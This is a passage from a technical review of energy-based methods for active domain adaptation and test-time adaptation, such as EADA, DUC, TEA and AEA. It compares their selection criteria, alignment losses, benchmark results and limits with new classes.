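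One reason the contribution is small may be that free energy and U partly measure the same thing. With two classes and a mean logit of zero, both rank pictures in the same order. Keeping the top half by free energy and then the top 2% of those by U therefore selects the same pictures as taking the top 1% by U alone.

This matters for the toy experiment with two rotated clusters, where EADA reduced the target error to 1.0%, compared with 8.5% for random choice. That experiment used a single-layer network with two classes. Unless the network's mean logit varied considerably between points, the filter contributed little to the result, which is then evidence for choosing points near the decision boundary.

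### Labelling the network's mistakes

A label seems most useful when the network would otherwise misclassify the picture. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happened on VisDA. The network misclassified 70.2% of the pictures that EADA chose in the first round and 66.5% in the fifth. The rate fell from 36.8% to 22.2% for CLUE, and from 83.6% to 77.3% for AADA, which favours uncertain pictures that a separate network recognises as belonging to the target.

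AADA found the most mistakes, but its accuracy was only 80.8%, lower than that of both CLUE and EADA. Xie and colleagues conclude that selecting more misclassified pictures doesn't necessarily improve the result, and that a good method has to find pictures that are representative as well as informative. This is reasonable, because correcting a mistake on a very odd picture may not help the network classify others. But the three methods also trained their networks differently, so the comparison can't show how useful each set of pictures would have been to the same network.

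The accuracy figures may be inflated, because Xie and colleagues test on the whole target, including the 5% of pictures that the network has trained on with labels. About 67% of EADA's selections were misclassified when it chose them, so memorising their labels alone could raise accuracy by up to 3.4 points (0.05 × 67). For CLUE, whose selections were misclassified 27% of the time on average, memorisation could add at most 1.4 points.

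Memorisation could therefore explain up to 2.0 points of EADA's 3.1-point lead over CLUE on VisDA. The real share is probably smaller, because later training would have corrected some of these mistakes anyway. Leaving the labelled pictures out of the test would also be unfair, since a method that picks hard pictures would then be tested on easier ones. Testing on a separate set of target pictures that no method may label would avoid both problems.

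### Typical pictures or outliers

Xie and colleagues reason that pictures with high free energy are unlike the source and therefore typical of the target. But a picture unlike the source isn't necessarily typical of the target, and the formula for free energy doesn't include how common such pictures are there. A badly blurred photograph can have high free energy without resembling most target photographs.

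EADA's second criterion doesn't necessarily remove such pictures, because a network may well give several classes similar energies when it can't recognise anything. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target photographs are useless blurs with high free energies and near-ties between their top classes. If the first round labels ten pictures, all ten could be blurs, because the filter has no upper limit that would exclude them. The poor result for free energy alone is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it, because the selected pictures might instead have been too similar to each other.

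Any method that scores pictures one at a time can select near-duplicates. If one photograph of a trash can scores highly, so will nine others taken from nearly the same angle. *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings* warns that choosing by uncertainty alone often yields either redundant batches or outliers. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) points out that a rule that keeps the selected pictures far apart may also pick outliers. *Combating Label Distribution Shift for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022) targets typical pictures more directly by looking for a set that best approximates the whole target distribution.

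Sun, Lu and Ling (2022), in *Local Context-Aware Active Domain Adaptation*, score each picture using its nearest neighbours in feature space. The score is high when the network's predictions for the picture are uncertain or disagree with those for its neighbours. They then add the neighbours' average score, so an uncertain picture ranks higher when the network is also unsure about its neighbours. Finally, they cluster the top candidates and label one picture per cluster to avoid labelling near-copies.

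Nguyen Huynh and Ta (2026), in *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage*, value a picture by what its label would do for the pictures around it. They work on one class at a time. For a candidate x, the score is the average over all unlabelled pictures u of:

uncertainty about u × increase in u's similarity to its nearest labelled example of the class

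Suppose an unlabelled picture of a trash can has a similarity of 0.3 to the nearest labelled one, and labelling a candidate would raise this to 0.8. With an uncertainty of 1, the candidate gains 0.5 from this picture. Once the candidate is labelled, a near-copy with the same similarity gains nothing. Nguyen Huynh and Ta plot the pictures of batteries and trash cans in Office-Home that an earlier method chose by individual scores. The chosen pictures cluster around the centre of their class. That method estimated each label's influence on the classifier and did not use free energy, so the plots give a reason to suspect the same fault in EADA but don't demonstrate it.

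### Other criteria with the same training

Sun and colleagues also compared several selection criteria on Office-Home, using identical training for each. They used ordinary fine-tuning and then MME, which also learns from the unlabelled target pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a 5% labelling budget.

| Criterion | Fine-tuning | MME |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 69.6 | 74.6 |
| Entropy of the predictions | 72.7 | 76.7 |
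| Gap between the top two classes | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLUE | 72.8 | 76.7 |
| Neighbours (Sun and colleagues) | 75.3 | 78.2 |

Choosing examples by the gap between the top two classes and training with MME does as well as EADA, whose published figure is 76.7%. Choosing examples at random and training with MME beats fine-tuning with any criterion in the table except the one based on neighbours. Sun and colleagues did not test EADA's free energy filter with either MME or fine-tuning, so it might have chosen better pictures than the gap did.

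Safaei, VS and Patel (2025), in *Certainty and Uncertainty Guided Active Domain Adaptation*, found a similar pattern when they extended existing methods with a loss on unlabelled target pictures and with the network's own confident predictions as extra labels. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.4% for random choice and from 73.1% to 75.4% for the best earlier criterion in their comparison, so better training reduced the advantage of careful selection from 5.2 to 3.0 points. Their own criterion, which measures how poorly the labelled pictures determine a picture's features, reached 76.2%. They call this result better than the state of the art, but their tables omit EADA, whose published accuracy is half a point higher.

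Random choice at the same 5% budget on Office-Home scores 65.8% in the EADA paper, 67.9% in the paper by Safaei and colleagues, and 69.6% with Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning. This 3.8-point range is nearly as large as EADA's 4.2-point lead over CLUE. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports differences of up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. It treats repeated runs of random choice as the minimum standard and warns that selection methods can do no better than random choice under distribution shift, or even worse. *GALA* (2025) found that, with several source datasets, most selection strategies became less effective as the data became more complex.

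### Replacing free energy with evidence

*Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Calibration for Active Domain Adaptation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces free energy with another measure of unfamiliarity. Its method, DUC, turns each logit into an amount of evidence for its class, for example by taking its exponential. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. This distribution gets narrower as the evidence increases.

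DUC splits the prediction's entropy into two parts. Distribution uncertainty reflects how widely the possible probabilities spread, and data uncertainty is the average entropy that would remain if one knew the probabilities. In each round, DUC keeps the 10% of target examples with the highest distribution uncertainty, then labels the 10% of those with the highest data uncertainty.

This is closely related to free energy. If evidence is the exponential of the logit, the total evidence for a picture is Σ exp(f_k(x)), which equals exp(−F(x)). For example, two pictures might both have a probability of 50% for each of two classes, with evidence of 1 per class for the first picture and 10 for the second. The first then has a free energy of −0.69 and a distribution uncertainty of 0.193, while the second has a free energy of −3.00 and a distribution uncertainty of 0.024. When two pictures have the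 same class probabilities, the one with the higher free energy always has the higher distribution uncertainty.

Unlike EADA's training, DUC's includes an extra loss that penalises evidence for wrong classes when it departs from 1. This pulls the logits of those classes towards zero, so training no longer leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined.

DUC scored 78.0% on Office-Home and 88.9% on VisDA, 1.3 and 0.6 points above EADA. Mixue Xie and colleagues also ran all the methods themselves on miniDomainNet, a larger collection, where DUC reached 72.9%, EADA 70.8%, random choice 66.1% and CLUE 65.3%. EADA therefore also beat CLUE and random choice on a dataset that the EADA paper hadn't used, though the group that ran this test was not independent of the one that developed EADA.

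They also tried other selection criteria with DUC's training. On Office-Home, random selection reached 75.0%, entropy 76.7%, distribution uncertainty alone 77.1% and the two-stage selection 78.0%. As with EADA, combining a measure of unfamiliarity with a measure of confusion between classes worked better than either alone, but again by only a point or so.

### Radar signals and vision-language models

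Other groups have applied the approach outside photography. *LogAction* (2025) cites EADA as one of the inspirations for its method of detecting anomalies in software logs. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Adaptation for mmWave-based HAR via Rényi Entropy-based Uncertainty Estimation*, retested EADA on radar recordings of human movements such as clapping and drawing a circle. The source data came from two people in one position, and the target data added other positions and two more people.

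Without adaptation, accuracy on the target was 43.5%. EADA raised it to 85.2% with labels for 5% of the target, and MADA, which selects by entropy, reached 75.7%. Lin and colleagues' new method, which also builds a Dirichlet distribution from the exponentials of the network's outputs, reached 96.3%. But its accuracy fell to 81.5%, below EADA's, when it could not assign its own labels to the remaining target data. Replacing its uncertainty measure with ordinary entropy lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. Its lead over EADA therefore comes more from training than from choosing better recordings.

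*DAM* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP, with no target labels and no further training, classifies 87.2% of the VisDA photographs correctly. That is better than CLUE's 85.2% and 1.1 points below EADA. The comparison is uneven because CLIP had already been trained on an enormous number of captioned pictures, and VisDA's target consists of photographs of common objects. On Office-Home, CLIP reached 72.2%, well below EADA.

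Chen and colleagues then trained a network with help from CLIP and used three existing methods to choose 5% of the target for labelling:

| Selection method | Office-Home, without CLIP | Office-Home, with CLIP | VisDA, without CLIP | VisDA, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreSet | 75.2 | 83.9 | 85.9 | 92.0 |
| ELPT | 77.0 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 91.9 |
| MHPL | 79.3 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

CoreSet chooses images that together cover the feature space, ELPT is an energy-based method, and MHPL chooses uncertain images with close neighbours. CoreSet performed worst of the three without CLIP. With CLIP, it performed best on Office-Home, and the differences on VisDA almost disappeared. *Unified modality separation* (2025) argues that selection methods designed for image-only networks, including EADA, can't identify which labels a vision-language model needs. Free energy also performed much worse than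 softmax confidence when Zhu and colleagues used CLIP to detect new classes, so there is little reason to expect EADA's filter to work on a vision-language model without changes.

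## Adapting a model by lowering free energy on target data

EADA's training also lowers the free energy of unlabelled target images, so that the network treats them more like source images. Several later methods do something similar without target labels. But training can lower the free energy of target images without improving the network's accuracy on them.

### EADA's alignment loss

For each unlabelled target picture x, Xie and colleagues add this term to the training loss:

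alignment loss = max(0, F(x) − Δ)

Δ is the average free energy of the source pictures. If Δ is −10, a target picture with a free energy of −7 has a loss of 3, and one at −11 has a loss of 0. This loss has a weight of 0.01, so the first picture adds 0.03 to the total loss.

Computing Δ over all the source pictures at every step would be slow, so EADA keeps a moving average:

new Δ = λ × old Δ + (1 − λ) × average free energy of the source pictures in the current batch

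The weight λ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each update. With an old Δ of −10, a batch average of −11 and λ = 0.7, the new Δ is −10.3. On average, half the weight falls on the current batch and a quarter on the one before, so Δ mostly reflects the last few batches. Xie and colleagues found that this worked about as well as averaging over the whole source.

The loss doesn't quite make the two distributions match, because it reaches zero only when every target picture's free energy is at or below the source average, and many source pictures are above it. Suppose the source free energies are −12, −10 and −8, so that Δ, their average, is −10. A target with the same three values would still have an average loss of 0.67, because of the picture at −8. In tests on two tasks with loss weights from 0.001 to 0.1, accuracy first rose with the weight and then fell slightly.

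Removing the alignment loss lowered accuracy on Office-Home, and Xie and colleagues call the gains from including it "consistent and notable". They also report that EADA reduced two measures of the distance between source and target features, the A-distance and the maximum mean discrepancy. The A-distance measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of features apart, from 0 if it can only guess to 2 if it never errs. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two sets after the features are transformed.

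These distances are weaker evidence for the alignment loss than the accuracy test is. They come from a single Office-31 task and reflect all of EADA, which also trains on labels for some of the target pictures. Those labels could have brought the features together on their own.

### What happens to the predictions

Adding 3 to every logit of the picture with free energy −7 would reduce its alignment loss to zero without changing its class probabilities. If the network did this for all target pictures, the gap in average free energy could disappear without any change in accuracy.

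Gradient descent usually raises the logits by different amounts. If training adjusts the logits directly, a step that lowers free energy raises each logit in proportion to the probability of its class. In the earlier example with logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for airplane, a step of size 1 raises them by about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The free energy falls from −5.06 to −5.97, and the probability of "cat" rises from 94.6% to 97.8%.

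That is an improvement if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the network becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. If all three logits are equal, the step raises them equally and the predicted probabilities don't change. Lowering free energy therefore works much like training a network on its own predictions. It reinforces those predictions, and helps least with the pictures about which the network is most uncertain.

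Such training can still improve accuracy, because the network uses the same weights for every picture. If the network is right about most cartoon cats, strengthening those predictions may produce features that help it classify the others correctly. Whether this outweighs the reinforced mistakes depends on how accurate the network is at the start.

### Test-time Energy Adaptation

Test-time adaptation usually has no access to the source data, so it can't compute the source average that EADA needs. Yuan, Xu and colleagues, in *TEA* (2024), instead compare the test inputs with samples drawn from the model. Their method, Test-time Energy Adaptation, repeats two steps for each batch of test inputs:

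1. Generate artificial images by Langevin sampling, starting from noise.
2. Update the network to reduce the free energy of the test inputs minus that of the generated images.

As in JEM, the generated images prevent the network from simply lowering free energy everywhere. But the objective depends only on free energies, so the network could still satisfy it without changing any predictions, by adding the same amount to all of an image's logits and varying that amount between images.

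TEA also differs from EADA in its aim, which is to make free energy low where target inputs are common, whatever its values on the source. In one test, Yuan and colleagues adapted a network trained on upright MNIST digits to digits rotated by 90 degrees. The images they then generated resembled the rotated digits, so the adapted free energy contained information about the target. This adaptation is a drawback for anyone who wants to detect departures from the source, because the source is no longer the adapted network's reference.

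TEA changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale features using their average and spread and hold about 1% of the network's parameters. Many methods first replace the source averages and spreads in these layers with those of the target batch, which requires no loss function. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, this alone raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. TENT, which trains the network to lower the entropy of its predictions and so make them more certain, reached 81.4%, and TEA reached 83.3%, so most of the improvement came from the new averages and spreads.

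TEA also improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch fell slightly, from 4.11% to 4.02%, and the largest mismatch in any confidence range fell from 58.0% to 47.4%. TENT made both slightly worse.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. On clean TinyImageNet pictures, where there was no shift to correct, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 51.7% with TEA. New normalisation statistics alone lowered it to 45.0%, so TEA recovered part of the loss. The same happened on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when the network had learned from cartoons. Its average accuracy on the other three styles was 34.0% without adaptation, 24.9% with new statistics and 30.1% with TEA.

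### Adaptive Energy Alignment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Energy Alignment for Accelerating Test-Time Adaptation*, aim to reduce the gap quickly and without generating any images. They start from TENT's loss, the entropy of the predictions, which they split into two parts:

entropy = Σ p(y | x) E(x, y) − F(x), where the sum runs over all labels y

Minimising the first part lowers the energies of the likely labels, but minimising −F(x) raises free energy. Choi and colleagues argue that this conflict makes adaptation slow. If training adjusts the logits directly, one can show that the first part lowers free energy at least as much as the second raises it, so a small step to lower entropy never raises free energy. However, it lowers free energy slowly. With two classes at 80% and 20%, a direct step on free energy lowers it about five times as much.

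Their method, Adaptive Energy Alignment (AEA), keeps the entropy loss and adds two others. The first is:

energy loss = log(1 + exp(F(x) − S))

S replaces the average free energy of the source data, which is unknown. It is the average free energy of the target images with the lowest values in the batch, apparently the lower half. This loss is a smooth version of EADA's that slightly lowers the free energy even of images already below S.

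S comes from the target batch, so the loss doesn't measure the gap between source and target. If the free energy of every image in the batch fell by 3, S would also fall by 3 and the loss would not change. But if training treats S as fixed within each step, the gradient pushes every image's free energy down.

The second addition compares an image's logits with a typical pattern for its predicted class. AEA gets this pattern by feeding the class's weight vector into the last layer as if it were a set of features. Classes with similar weights, perhaps cat and dog, then receive similar logits. The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the pattern and the image's logits. It applies only to confident predictions and counts the most confident ones more heavily.

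Choi and colleagues introduce this loss because the energy loss alone tends to raise the logits of all classes. If the pattern is (2, −1, −1) and an image has logits of (4, −2, −2), their cosine is 1. Adding 3 to each logit gives (7, 1, 1) and reduces the cosine to 0.69. So when the pattern has a mean of zero, the loss penalises lowering free energy by raising all logits equally. It still relies on the predicted class, so it can reinforce a confident mistake.

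The table gives the error rates, in per cent, that Choi and colleagues measured on the most severe corruptions. They used a ResNet-26 for the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for TinyImageNet. SHOT combines entropy minimisation with pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions used as training labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.4 | 68.7 | 83.5 |
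| New normalisation statistics | 27.5 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| TENT | 24.0 | 53.6 | 63.3 |
| SHOT | 22.1 | 49.9 | 62.2 |
| TEA | 22.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| AEA | 19.5 | 49.0 | 61.0 |

AEA has the lowest error on all three, but it beats SHOT by only about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. New normalisation statistics account for 61% to 83% of AEA's total improvement. TEA did slightly worse than TENT on CIFAR-100 but beat it by 2 points in Yuan and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of these methods depends on the network and the settings.

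AEA's clearest advantage is that it adapts quickly. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, its average error was 60.5% after adapting on 50,000 pictures per corruption, against 61.1% for the best competitor. With only 10,000 pictures, its error was 62.0%, against 66.0%. It also uses little memory, since it needs only the logits and the last layer's weights. On TinyImageNet it used 9,367 MiB of graphics memory per batch, compared with 9,362 for TENT and 16,449 for TEA.

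### A smaller gap and better accuracy

Choi and colleagues also measured free energy and accuracy together on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adding one loss at a time.

| Losses used | Source free energy | Target free energy | Gap | Target accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10.26 | −6.85 | 3.41 | 61.5 |
| Entropy | −10.54 | −7.35 | 3.19 | 64.8 |
| Entropy and energy | −11.26 | −8.81 | 2.45 | 71.0 |
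| All three | −10.83 | −9.28 | 1.55 | 72.1 |

Adding 3.41 to every target logit in the first row would have closed the gap and left accuracy at 61.5%. Training closed just over half the gap and raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so it did more than add a constant to the logits.

However, the reduction in the gap does not reliably predict the gain in accuracy. Adding the energy loss reduced the gap by 0.74 and raised accuracy by 6.2 points, while adding the third loss reduced the gap by 0.90 but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. The energy loss also lowered the free energy of source images by 0.72, so the gap shrank by only about half as much as the free energy of target images fell.

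As another check, Choi and colleagues compared the average features of source images in each true class with those of images corrupted by noise. The average distance was 5.18 without adaptation. After ten batches it was 1.87 with TENT and 1.58 with AEA, and after 150 batches it was 1.41 with TENT and 0.71 with AEA. The early drop probably comes mostly from the new normalisation statistics, but both methods use these, so they don't explain the later difference between TENT and AEA.

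The reduced distance is better evidence of adaptation than the gap. Adding a constant to the logits wouldn't normally bring the average features of each class together. Shrinking all the features would also reduce the distance, but it would usually raise free energy, and here free energy fell. But two classes can have the right averages and still overlap, so the distance can't replace a test of accuracy. Measuring either the distance or accuracy requires labels for some target images, which a user of test-time adaptation may not have.

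The results for individual corruptions also show the risk of reinforcing mistakes. When Choi and colleagues reduced the contrast of TinyImageNet pictures, the error was 86.5% with new normalisation statistics and 90.3% with AEA. For a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures with artificial snow, the error rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 86.5% with TENT and 88.6% with AEA. In both cases, the network was wrong about more than three quarters of the pictures before these methods began to train it on its own predictions.

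### Changing the input instead of the model

*Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Xiao, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) changes the features of each target input and keeps the network's weights fixed. It computes the energy with a separate network, trained to give low values to source features, rather than from the classifier's logits. The method needs several source domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and learns to move features from one domain towards another.

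Given a painting, the method computes its features and moves them towards lower energy with 20 steps of Langevin sampling. It does this once for each source domain, passes each result to that domain's classifier and averages the predictions. In one example, the classifier's probability for the correct class, "house", rose from 0.02% to 99.7%.

The energy function stays fixed during this process, so only changes to the features can lower a painting's energy. These changes could move the features of a painted dog towards those of cats in the source photographs, where energy is just as low. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues extract a summary of the apparent class from the original features and keep it fixed as an extra input to the energy function.

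The precaution works only partly. On paintings, accuracy rose for about the first 80 steps and then fell slightly. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the summary with one computed from the true class, accuracy rose further and stayed stable after 100 steps. This is impossible in practice because the true class is unknown, but it shows that the decline came from poor information about the class.

Across four image and tweet datasets and several networks, 50 sampling steps raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points compared with the unadapted classifiers. On PACS with a ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.1%. The method can adapt to a single input, whereas TEA and AEA learn from batches. It also can't accumulate mistakes in the weights, but it must repeat the sampling for every new input.

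### Free energy as a filter for pseudo-labels

A network that trains on its own predictions should ideally skip the wrong ones. In 2023, Herath, Fernando and colleagues, in *Energy-based Self-Training and Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed using free energy to select target pictures for this purpose. They use a vision transformer, whose attention weights indicate which patches of a picture contribute most to its prediction. The filter works as follows:

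1. Find the patches to which the network pays most attention, and those to which it pays least.
2. Compute the free energy of the picture once with each set of patches.
3. Pass the picture if the version with the most attended patches has the lower free energy.
4. Use the predicted label for training only if the picture also passes an existing test of whether its predictions are consistent.

A picture passes the filter if the patches the network attends to have lower free energy than the rest. For example, a dog picture passes if its attended patches have a free energy of −8 and the rest −5. If the values are reversed, it fails, which suggests that the network is attending to the wrong part. The filter needs no threshold because it compares two values from the same picture and network, and a shift that changes both equally cancels out.

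The comparison tests which part of the image the network focuses on, not whether its label is right, so a network that focuses on a dog but labels it a cat can pass. Consistent predictions don't rule this out either, because a network can make the same mistake every time.

Herath and colleagues also train with EADA's alignment loss, but found that on its own it often made training unstable, because free energy has no upper or lower limit. They therefore penalise the difference between each free energy and its standardised value, which pushes the free energies in both domains towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They apply a similar penalty to the energies of the individual classes. The two penalties limit the scale but don't fix it exactly, because they can't both reach zero. If the energies average 0 over K classes, the average free energy is at most −log K, or about −2.5 for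 the twelve classes of VisDA.

The complete method improved on the best earlier one by a relative 2.2% to 3.3% on DomainNet, Office-Home and VisDA-2017. At an accuracy of 80%, a relative gain of 2.2% is about 1.8 points. The reported gains are for the filter, the alignment loss and the penalties together, so they don't measure how much the filter contributes.

### Targets that contain new classes

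Choi et al. and Herath et al. both assume that the source and target have the same classes. If they don't, lowering the free energy of every target input can remove the signal that would have revealed the difference.

Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs gives source photographs an average free energy of −10, and a detector flags anything above −8. Cartoon cats have a free energy of −7 and photographs of airplanes −6, so the detector flags both. If adaptation then lowers both to −10, the detector will accept them. That is right for the cartoon cats, but it also lets the airplanes through as cats or dogs. The network will probably classify the airplanes with more confidence than before, because each adaptation step strengthens the class it already scores highest.

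Keeping an unadapted copy of the network for detection would preserve the old free energies but require running a second network. The copy would also still flag cartoon cats. The adapted network would still have trained on airplanes, unless one removed the new classes before adapting.

Free energy is badly suited to filtering new classes out of the target data, because both a new style and a new class can raise it. In the CLIP tests by Zhu and colleagues, a threshold that accepted 95% of known-class pictures in changed styles also accepted 84% of new-class pictures. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 target pictures showed new classes, about 168 of them would enter training, along with 760 of the others. ΔEnergy, which largely follows softmax confidence, would still let through about 134 of the 200.

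A stricter threshold would exclude more airplanes, but it would also exclude the cartoon cats with the highest free energy, which may be the ones the network could learn most from. Herath and colleagues' filter doesn't solve this problem either. An airplane against an empty sky could easily pass if the network attends to the airplane and assigns it lower free energy than the sky.
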